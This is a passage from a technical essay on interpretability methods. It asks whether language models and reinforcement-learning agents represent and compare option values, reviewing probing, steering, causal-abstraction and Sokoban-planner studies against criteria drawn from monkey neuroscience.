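The way the states were selected weakens this apparent evidence that the agents don't use the signal. Luo and colleagues sampled 48 actions at each state and kept only states where the model clicked on at least two different products. If a strong value signal usually settles the choice, this filter would have removed the states where it did. For the same reason, the 39.8% to 43.9% in the table does not describe shopping decisions in general.

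Some of the grid "errors" may also come from how value is defined. The prompt describes unknown cells as neither free nor blocked, while the definition counts them as free. An agent that cautiously takes a longer route through known cells would be wrong under that definition. Caution can't explain most of the failures, though, since 81% of the smallest model's runs included back-and-forth loops.

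### What the probe might be reading

A probe can produce a value that the model never computes. Luo and colleagues also trained probes to read the map itself, and these got all 25 cells right on 72% to 80% of states. The prompt supplies the map, the agent's position and the goal, which together determine the values. A linear probe can't search for a path, because it only adds up weighted activities. But the hidden state contains thousands of activities that mix these facts in different ways, and on a 5×5 grid, a weighted sum of enough of them might come close to the right distances, much as the random units of the reservoir network seemed to signal value.

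Luo and colleagues compared the probe with Manhattan distance, which is the number of steps to the goal if nothing is in the way. The probe stayed accurate where a known obstacle forces a detour, so it uses more than the positions of the agent and the goal. It could still be combining those with obstacle positions.

They could also read the distance to the goal from every open cell on the map, and they take this as evidence that the model holds a value map of the whole grid. But the agent needs at most four of these distances to choose a move, so the probe could equally be computing them from the layout. One test would be to train the same kind of probe on distances the agent has no use for, such as those to a cell that isn't the goal. If the probe predicts these just as well, its accuracy for the goal is poor evidence that the model evaluates moves.

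The shop probe raises another problem, because it works on the difference between the activities for two products. That sounds like a comparison, but for any set of weights w,

w · (h₁ − h₂) = w · h₁ − w · h₂

so the probe could be scoring each product separately, with the subtraction happening only in the probe. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, makes this point about probes that predict which of two replies a person preferred. An earlier version of that paper had reported 84.5% accuracy for a linear probe and concluded that the model encodes preference as a comparison. In the new version, the accuracy is about 61%, and Kirin argues that linear probes can't settle whether there is a comparison.

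Even if the models compute these values, they may not compare them. An agent could have accurate distances for all four moves and still choose with a direct policy, such as heading straight for the goal or repeating a recent move. The rat experiments suggested that value signals might be used for learning instead of choice. That explanation is hard to apply to these models, because their weights stayed fixed throughout.

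### Pushing the choice

Luo and colleagues next tried to change the agents' choices by steering. They pushed the hidden state towards the action the probe favoured and measured how much more likely that action became relative to the alternative. One method moved the hidden state along the probe's direction, far enough that the probe's reading should rise by a chosen amount. This had little effect at most of the network's layers (its successive stages of processing).

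The other method, which they call Natural Value Transport, starts from pairs of cases that differ in value. In the grid, the two prompts in a pair differ only in whether one cell is free or blocked. In the shop, the pair is two products on the same page. The method fits a matrix B so that

Δh ≈ B Δv

where Δv is the difference in value within a pair and Δh is the difference in activity. To steer, the researchers choose a change in value δv and add B δv to the hidden state, multiplied by a strength. This shifted choices towards the favoured action more consistently, particularly at later layers.

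The two directions can differ. Suppose one unit's activity is the value plus noise, and another unit carries only the noise. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first. The smallest change that raises its reading by 1 adds 0.5 to the first unit and takes 0.5 from the second. But when the value itself rises by 1, the first unit rises by 1 and the second doesn't change. If a later layer adds the two units together, the probe's change leaves the sum the same, while the natural change raises it by 1. So a model may use the value even if changing its activity along the probe's direction has no effect.

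The probe's edit was also smaller in some cases, so Luo and colleagues scaled it up to match. The scaled edit worked at some layers, but with no consistent pattern across tasks. Random directions of the same size, and directions from a scrambled version of the method, did not consistently reproduce the effect either, so the edit's direction matters as well as its size.

It is less clear that the natural direction represents value. In the grid pairs, the edited cell is next to the agent, so the direction may partly signal to later layers that a neighbouring cell is blocked. An agent with a direct policy would respond to that signal without comparing anything. Pairs in which only the goal moves would avoid this problem, because the values would change while every move stayed possible.

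Finally, Luo and colleagues steered the agents through whole episodes, using the probe to pick an action and the natural direction to push the model towards it:

| Model | Success in the grid | Mean reward in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14% → 30% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 58% → 64% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| Qwen 32B | 59% → 68% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

The grid figures come from 100 maps, so the middle row's gain of six maps could easily be due to chance. Luo and colleagues also replaced any grid move into a known obstacle or off the map with the highest-scoring valid move. If the unsteered runs didn't have the same correction, it may account for part of the gain.

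In these runs, the comparison also takes place outside the model. The probe scores the actions, the researchers' program picks the best one, and the edit pushes the model to take it. The improvement is good evidence that the scores are useful and that the edit works, but not that the model has its own route from value to choice and fails to use it.

### Utilities that language models reveal by choosing

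Luo and colleagues trained their probes on which action was better for the task. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, instead trained probes on what models choose, as researchers do with monkeys. They gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked which the model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, then fitted

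P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution that most of the monkey studies use for their choice curves. The fit improved with the size of the model, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, with x over y, y over z and z over x.

Their probes then predicted each outcome's utility from the hidden state when the model received only that outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. A signal that exists before the model receives any alternative resembles an offer value, but it would still have to pass a menu test.

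Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This is consistent with models using their utilities to choose. But the training texts that led a model to rank one painting first could also have led it to name that painting, without a utility influencing the answer. The study did not change the value signal to see whether choices changed with it.

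Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested both possibilities more directly. They had models choose which of two tasks to carry out, such as a maths problem or a piece of fiction, and fitted utilities to the choices. A probe trained on single tasks predicted the utilities of new tasks with a correlation of 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. It predicted them better than a probe trained on a separate network that only encodes text, so the content of the tasks does not fully explain its accuracy.

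They also changed the models' preferences while keeping the tasks the same. By default, the probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the order reversed, but the text-only probe still scored harmless tasks higher. This is similar to changing a monkey's preference without changing the juices. The grid and shop experiments lack this kind of control.

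Gilg and colleagues then steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction at one task's tokens and subtracting it at the other's. The chance that the model chose the first task rose from about 1% with the strongest steering against it to about 99% with the strongest steering towards it. Random directions of the same size had no effect. Because the two options occupy separate tokens, the researchers could raise one value and lower the other, which is hard to do with electrodes in the OFC.

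Steering along a probe's direction worked here but did little in Luo and colleagues' study. The two studies differ in their models and tasks, and also in what their probes were trained to predict. A probe trained on choices should find activity that leads to choices, whether or not that activity represents worth, while a probe trained on correct answers can find information that the model never uses. Gilg and colleagues also consider whether their direction reflects compliance with the prompt. They argue against this partly because steering could make a model choose tasks that its assigned character would avoid.

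When both tasks were harmless, lowering one task's value signal was enough to control the model's choice, but raising it had only a small effect. This leaves doubt about whether the model compares the two values. Gilg and colleagues suggest that raising the signal did little because most harmless tasks already have values near the top of the scale. Alternatively, the model may reject a task whose signal falls too low and take whatever remains, which requires no comparison. Lowering both signals by the same amount would help distinguish these explanations. If the model compares the tasks, its choice should stay roughly the same, but if it rejects anything below a threshold, it should start refusing both.

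In Gemma, steering the signal was most effective at layer 23, while the probe generalised best at layer 32. A researcher who steered only where the probe performed best could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the signal.

Other steering directions change how firmly a model chooses without consistently pushing it towards one option. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) examines word order in phrases such as "men and women". Steering mostly changed how strongly a model favoured the order it already preferred. In the choice function for juices, this would be a change in η, not in ρ.

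### Competing plans in Sokoban

The agents described so far choose among options given in the prompt, but an agent playing Sokoban has to work out its own plans. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a recurrent network that had learned the game through reinforcement learning, without a built-in planner.

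The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the grid. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of these channels hold plans. For example, a high number for a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Erasing what the 59 plan channels carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut the share by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen plan channels cut it by 41.3%.

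The network builds its plans from both ends. It marks possible first pushes beside each box and possible last pushes beside each target, and its connections then extend these marks into lines, square by square. When a line runs into a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and erases it, so another route can grow. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires a system to search through possible plans, and researchers can observe the candidate plans forming in this network.

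Plans also suppress one another. When two routes leave the same square in different directions, each direction's channel inhibits the others. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes, one starting down and the other right. Both were active at the start, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers set the connections between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

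That is the test the cortical models suggest, and it gives the best evidence of learned competition in any of these agents. It shows what happens to the plans, but not whether the agent then plays badly. The agent might still play well without the earlier competition, because later connections suppress rival directions again when the network picks its next move. The inhibition acts only among channels for roughly the next ten steps. Plans for later steps stay active at the same time, so a researcher who examined only those would find no competition.

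The pattern of inhibition appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. To follow its development, Taufeeque and colleagues used the measure

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

where "self" is the average connection from a direction's channels to themselves and "cross" is the average connection to other directions. The measure is 1 whenever the first is positive and the second negative, even if both are tiny, so it dates the pattern but says nothing about its strength. Most of the four other networks that they trained developed a similar pattern.

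It is less certain that the plans compete on their value. Taufeeque and colleagues believe that the activity resembles an action value, because targets raise it and obstacles lower it. But the activity doesn't reflect the length of a route, even though each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. They showed this by starting the network with a 13-square route and a 7-square route already drawn, each two squares short of completion. The network picked the longer one, although its six extra pushes would reduce the reward by at least 0.6. When the longer route had three squares left instead of two, the network picked the shorter one.

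In normal play, short routes usually connect first, so the agent behaves as if it compared their lengths, but the internal process is closer to a race between growing plans. Taufeeque and colleagues regard the network as an example of the learned optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues described. The network does search, but calling its objective "explicitly represented" goes too far, because its preference for short routes comes from how fast plans grow and no activity represents route length.

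### The signals that each study tested

Only the Sokoban study looked for suppression between alternatives, and none of the four looked for a chosen value:

| Study | Value of each option | Chosen value | Choice | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | readable by a probe | no test | measured from the output and shifted by steering | no test |
| Mazeika and colleagues | readable for outcomes shown alone | no test | measured from answers | no test |
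| Gilg and colleagues | readable for tasks shown alone, and steering it changes choices | no test | measured from the output and controlled by steering | no test |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | plan strength, which ignores the cost of length | no test | found in channels for the next move | found between directions |

The grid data would suit a search for chosen value, because on 36% to 59% of grid states the agents chose a move whose value was lower than the highest available. A probe could test which of these two values the hidden state tracks at the end of the prompt. If it tracked the lower one, the choice would already have influenced the hidden state before the model wrote its answer. Researchers could then search earlier layers for the point where the hidden state stops representing all four values and represents only the chosen one.

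## Applying the criteria to an artificial network

Researchers can read and change any activity inside an artificial network, and rerun the same input as often as they like. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed that even this much access does not guarantee understanding. They applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulated MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles, and could check the results because engineers know exactly how the chip works.

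"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing each of a simulated processor's 3,510 transistors in turn and checking whether three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for only some of the games, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. But the transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in an addition, that aren't specific to any game. A few transistors were also strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they had no direct role in setting it.

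Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, and they think a correct hypothesis about its structure would be fairly easy to test. Both points favour testing one specific hypothesis, that a network compares values in a simple choice task, over cataloguing what its units respond to.

### Separate signals for each option

In monkeys, the search for a comparison began with cells that followed the value of one juice. In an artificial network, the equivalent is more often a direction, a pattern of activity spread over many units. Suppose the hidden state is

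h = VA u + VB v + everything else

where u and v are lists of numbers, one per unit. Most units may respond to both values, but a linear probe can still read VA and ignore VB as long as u and v point along different lines. If v = −u, the hidden state contains only the difference between the values, and no probe can recover both. A network that has already subtracted one value from the other would fail the test at that layer, so the researcher should also try earlier ones.

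To run the test, the researcher varies the two values independently, trains a probe for each on some of the offers and tests it on the rest. Testing on held-out offers is essential because a probe that reads 500 units can fit almost any 100 numbers perfectly. The probe for A should give the same reading when only B changes. An untrained copy of the network provides a baseline, since random connections alone produced OFC-like tuning in the reservoir network.

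*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which standard brain-scan analyses made a dead salmon appear to respond to social scenes. It warns that probes, and even some causal analyses, can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. It recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

A successful probe is also weak evidence of what the network uses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between information being present, being readable by a linear probe, and needing a more complex probe to extract it. None of these implies that the network uses the information. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer found the right answer on 73.9% of trials in which the model had given a wrong one.

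Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features a probe reads with those a model uses. Their probe predicted from Gemma-2-9B's activity whether the model would treat a statement as true. They split that activity into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activity using a few features at a time. Only 2 of the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe were also among the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

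The test therefore survives as a way to find candidate signals, but it is much weaker evidence of comparison than it first appears.

### Moving a signal from one menu to another

A value signal for B should be the same whether the alternative is A or C. This is easy to test in a network, because the researcher can change the alternative and keep the rest of the input the same. A probe for B's value, trained only on menus that pair B with C, should also work on menus that pair B with A.

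Most language models process text from left to right, so activity at the first option's tokens can't depend on an option that comes later. That activity therefore passes the menu test trivially. The test is informative only at the second option's tokens or after both options, where the network could have mixed the two values.

Artificial networks also allow a stronger version of the test, in which the researcher copies the signal from one menu to another and checks whether the choice changes as it should. The method comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain it in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores the result, and then adds the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, it should store 3 and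 answer 6. The researcher also runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, then copies the activity from the suspected storage location into the same place in the first run. If the hypothesis is right, this replaces the stored 3 with 9, and the network answers 12.

This is an interchange intervention. The hypothesis passes if the network gives the predicted answer for all or nearly all pairs of inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses the share of correct predictions to measure how closely an algorithm fits a network.

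A simple algorithm for choice would store the values of two options, VA and VB, and pick the option with the larger value. To test whether a network works this way, the researcher copies the suspected signal for VB from one run into another and predicts the choice. The share of correct predictions can mislead, because most swaps shouldn't change the choice. A swap should change it only when A's value lies between the old and new values of B, which happens a third of the time if the three values are independent and evenly spread over the same range. A network whose choices didn't depend on the swapped signal would therefore still match 67% of the predictions. The researcher should report results separately for the swaps that ought to change the choice.

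When a value is spread over many units, the researcher also has to find the direction to swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduces a method that learns a rotation of the hidden state, so that a swap can replace one direction and leave the rest unchanged. A good score is weaker evidence when this search has more freedom. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a search that can use any reversible function can match every network to every algorithm that solves the same task. In the paper's experiments, flexible searches scored 100% on language models with random weights.

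A researcher should use the simplest search that works, ideally one that measures a direction from natural changes in value rather than training it to produce the predicted choices. With that precaution, menu invariance is more useful in artificial networks than it was in monkeys, because the researcher can test whether the network uses the same signal in different menus.

### Layers in place of time

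If researchers treat layers as steps in time, they can train probes for the values and the choice at every layer to see where each becomes readable. They can also use the logit lens, which applies the network's own output step to an earlier layer. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that the hidden states of language models already resemble next-token predictions under this lens.

But as with the shop probe, the probe itself may subtract one value from the other. It would then decode the "choice" from the layer where the values first appear, even if the network hadn't compared them yet. It helps to test offers where the network picks the worse option, because there the actual choice differs from the one the values imply.

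Signals also tend to stay readable in layers after the network has stopped using them. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the full hidden state of Chameleon-7B scored 100% at all 32 layers, so its accuracy could not identify layer 5 as the place where intervening along the direction under study had its largest effect.

Swapping signals layer by layer gives better evidence about order. Suppose the network picks A from 1A:1B and B from 1A:2B. The researcher copies only the signal for B's value from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. At layers before the network has compared the values, this should switch the choice to B. At later layers it should have no effect, even though a probe can still read the value. There, only swapping a later signal, such as the difference between the values, should switch the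 choice. If swapping B's value switches the choice all the way to the last layer, the comparison probably happens in the output step.

### Adding noise to a deterministic network

The random variation that can help predict a monkey's choices has no counterpart inside most trained networks. Many language models vary their answers by drawing the next token at random from the final probabilities, but this randomness enters after the last layer, so nothing inside the network could have predicted the draw.

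Adding noise turns a test based on correlation into an intervention, and the researcher can decide which signals share the noise.

Suppose A is worth 3 and B is worth 2, and the researcher adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each value's signal. If the two amounts are independent, a network that picks the larger value switches to B on about 8% of trials. If both signals get the same random amount, the difference between them doesn't change, and the network never switches.

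Suppose another network has learned to accept B over A only when B is worth more than 3, without using A's current value. It switches its choice on about 2% of trials whether the noise is independent or shared. The effect of shared noise therefore distinguishes the two networks, although they make the same choices without it. This prediction assumes that the comparing network subtracts one value from the other. If its choices depend on the ratio of the values instead, the shared noise has to be proportional to each value.

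### Suppressed losers and the output rule

Following the basal ganglia models, a researcher can check whether a losing option's signal falls as the winning option's signal gets stronger, then remove the suppression to see whether the choices change. In a network, the researcher can track the losing signal from layer to layer. This approach has partly worked for competing plans in the Sokoban agent, although nobody has shown that the agent's play depends on the suppression.

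The output of a network nearly always passes this test, which is why it can't count there. Most networks finish with one score per option and a fixed rule that turns the scores into a choice. The rule may take the largest score, or it may be a softmax, which gives option i the probability

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

A softmax converts scores of 3, 2 and 1 into probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the first score rises to 4, the second option's probability falls to about 11%, although its score is still 2. This drop comes entirely from dividing by the sum of the exponentiated scores, even though it looks as if the second option was suppressed.

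The hardest difference to deal with between brains and artificial networks is that an artificial network can score each option separately and leave the choice to a line of code outside the network. A brain has no external program to pick the highest firing rate, so something in it has to settle the competition. A network that leaves the choice to code needs no learned competition, and a search for mutual inhibition in it would correctly find none.

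The scores also complicate the menu test. As in Bogacz and Gurney's formula, adding the same number to every score has no effect, so a network's score for B may vary between menus without affecting its choices. For menus of three or more options, a better test is whether the difference between B's and C's scores stays the same when A changes.

### Whether the output rule counts as comparison

One answer is that a network that scores each option separately still compares them, because its choice depends on the relative size of the scores. It will handle new pairs of options sensibly if it scores each option well. The hard part is putting apples and grapes on a common scale, which the network learned to do in training. With a softmax, each training step adjusts a score according to the probabilities of all the options, so the network learns scores that work when the choice rule compares them.

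Where the subtraction happens may also be too small a detail to decide whether a network contains a learned comparison. Taking the larger of VA and VB gives the same choice as computing VA − VB and checking its sign. A designer could replace the two scores with a single output that receives VA with a weight of 1 and VB with a weight of −1. If training found those two weights, the network would contain a learned comparison, even though only its final unit had changed.

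The opposite answer is that the built-in rule shouldn't count, because a comparison mechanism has to be learned. Otherwise, every image classifier that scores "cat" above "dog" would compare alternatives, and so would a network with random weights. The criterion would then apply to nearly every network, and researchers couldn't use it to find out what any of them had learned. The scores also don't have to represent worth. In a direct policy trained to copy an expert, they may reflect only how often the expert took each action.

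Causal abstraction doesn't settle whether the comparison happens inside the network. Sutter and colleagues (2025) define the algorithm's output as the network's highest-scoring answer. The algorithm "compute two values and take the larger" would therefore perfectly fit a network that computes a separate score for each answer, even if the only comparison were the fixed rule that picks the highest score.

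Sun and Toneva (2026) offer a principle that at least shows where the disagreement lies. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, they call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this definition, "score each option and take the largest" differs from "let the options suppress one another until one is left", because a network without inhibition can implement only the first. But they also tie an interpretation to a chosen level of detail. If only the values and the final choice matter, both descriptions reduce to picking the option with the highest value.

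They also turned the principle into a test that doesn't require knowing either network's algorithm. The test generates a family of variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its answers, then checks whether the two families can be distinguished by their internal activity. Sun and Toneva tried it on six hand-written methods for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four methods sorted the list and two counted. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers barely distinguished them. On a scale where 1 means that two families can't be distinguished by their activity, sorting methods compared with each other scored 0.43 on average, while sorting methods compared with counting methods scored 0.01.

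A researcher could build reference networks for the juice task in the same way, some with mutual inhibition and some with separate scores, and see which family an unknown network resembles. But generating the variants requires knowing which parts don't matter, and finding that out often takes most of the effort.

It is probably most useful to report separately whether the network puts the options on a common scale that determines its choice and whether it has learned to make them compete. The first finding matters more for predicting what an agent will do with new options, while the second mainly helps in working out where to intervene.

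### A toy case with three options

As in the range experiment on monkeys, an intervention on a network should produce an error that the researcher predicts in advance. Suppose a network chooses between options A, B and C, worth 3, 2 and 1 per drop. The researcher runs the network on 1B:1C and 2B:1C and subtracts the first hidden state from the second. The difference is an edit that should raise B's value from 2 to 4. The network chooses B both times, so the edit can't simply be a switch from another option to B.

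The researcher then adds this edit while the network is processing 1A:1B. A is worth 3, so a network that compares values should now choose B instead of A. At 40% strength, the edit makes B worth only 2.8, so the network should still choose A, but at 60% B is worth 3.2 and the network should choose it. Edits of the same size in random directions should have no consistent effect. Luo and colleagues used a similar check on language models, fitting a line to the change in preference as edit strength increased.

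A network might have memorised a table, with one unit for each menu it has seen. Each unit adds the same amount to one option's score. The edit turns on the unit for 2B:1C and makes the unit for 1B:1C negative. Both units act on B's score, so their effects cancel. The network still picks A, so it fails the test, as it should.

But a slightly different table passes, one in which each unit votes with a strength equal to the difference in value between the two options on its menu. The unit for 2B:1C votes for B with a strength of 3, and the unit for 1B:1C with a strength of 1. The edit therefore adds 2 votes for B, while the unit for 1A:1B gives A only 1 vote, so B wins. Training can plausibly produce such a table, because networks are often more confident when the options differ more in value.

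A third kind of network can pass the test without using A's value. It has a real signal for B's value but compares that signal with a fixed threshold, which is 3 if the alternative is A and 1 if the alternative is C. Raising B's value to 4 puts it above the threshold for A, so the network chooses B.

Two further interventions expose these networks. The first erases the B direction, as measured on menus with C, while the network processes 1A:2B. Without the edit, B wins by 4 to 3. The second measures an edit for A by subtracting the hidden state for 1A:1C from the one for 2A:1C, and adds it on 1A:2B, which should raise A from 3 to 6. The four networks would make these choices:

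| Network | 1A:1B with B raised | 1A:2B with B's direction erased | 1A:2B with A raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (all four) | A | B | B |
| Compares values | B | A | A |
| Table with equal votes | A | B | B |
| Table with graded votes | B | B | A |
| Compares B with fixed bars | B | A | B |

Only the comparing network changes its choice in all three columns. The erasure doesn't change the graded table's choice because its unit for 1A:2B shares nothing with its units for B against C. The edit for A doesn't change the choice of the network with fixed bars because that network has no signal for how much A is on offer.

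Because any input can be rerun, the researcher can also do a simpler check, which is to add the B edit to 1A:1B and compare the result with the hidden state that the network reaches by itself on 1A:2B. The two should roughly match. In the comparing network, they match exactly if the values lie along separate directions. In the graded table, the edited state has three active units instead of one, a pattern that no real menu produces.

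### Passing for the wrong reason

A network can pass all of these intervention tests even if only its output rule compares the options. If its score for B is B's value, every edit works as predicted without any learned competition. The edits also show only that the network uses a signal that behaves like B's value on these menus. That signal could be the number of B squares multiplied by 2, and, as with the simplest networks, it is unclear whether this counts as a value or as a weight in a rule. Training copies of the network with different preferences would at least show whether the signal changes with those preferences.

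An edit might also make the network choose B without raising the value it assigns to B. This can be checked in agents that have an output predicting reward. If the edit has raised B's value to 4, the predicted reward on 1A:1B should rise from 3 to 4. If the agent picks B but predicts a reward of 2, the edit has changed only its choice. The check works only if the prediction is computed from activity downstream of the edit.

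Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a more troubling false positive in *Parasite Features*. They imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, with one extra unit that registers the subject's gender. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. But a trained edit can link the direction that reads gender to another that controls the verb. Swapping the signal from "the woman" into a sentence about "the man" then makes the verb plural, as if the model used gender to choose verb forms.

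They found such links in real models, using a search only slightly more flexible than a rotation. One link seemed to control whether Llama-3.1-8B carried the one when it added two-digit numbers. Removing the two directions involved only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence rather than proof that the model doesn't use these directions to add.

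The toy case is less exposed to this problem because its edit comes from natural differences between menus instead of from training on the desired choices. But the difference between 1B:1C and 2B:1C contains everything that changes when B doubles, including the number of squares, the expected reward and perhaps the network's confidence in B. Any of these could steer the choice on 1A:1B.

Sutter and colleagues suggest mapping the activity around the edit. They moved a model's hidden state to many points on a plane and recorded how the output changed at each. With a genuine feature, ordinary inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own outputs. Singular subjects, for example, lay in the region for singular verbs. With a parasite feature, all ordinary inputs lay in a region where the output didn't change, and the regions that controlled the output lay elsewhere. In the toy case,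 if the feature is genuine, ordinary menus on which B is worth more than A should already lie where the network chooses B.
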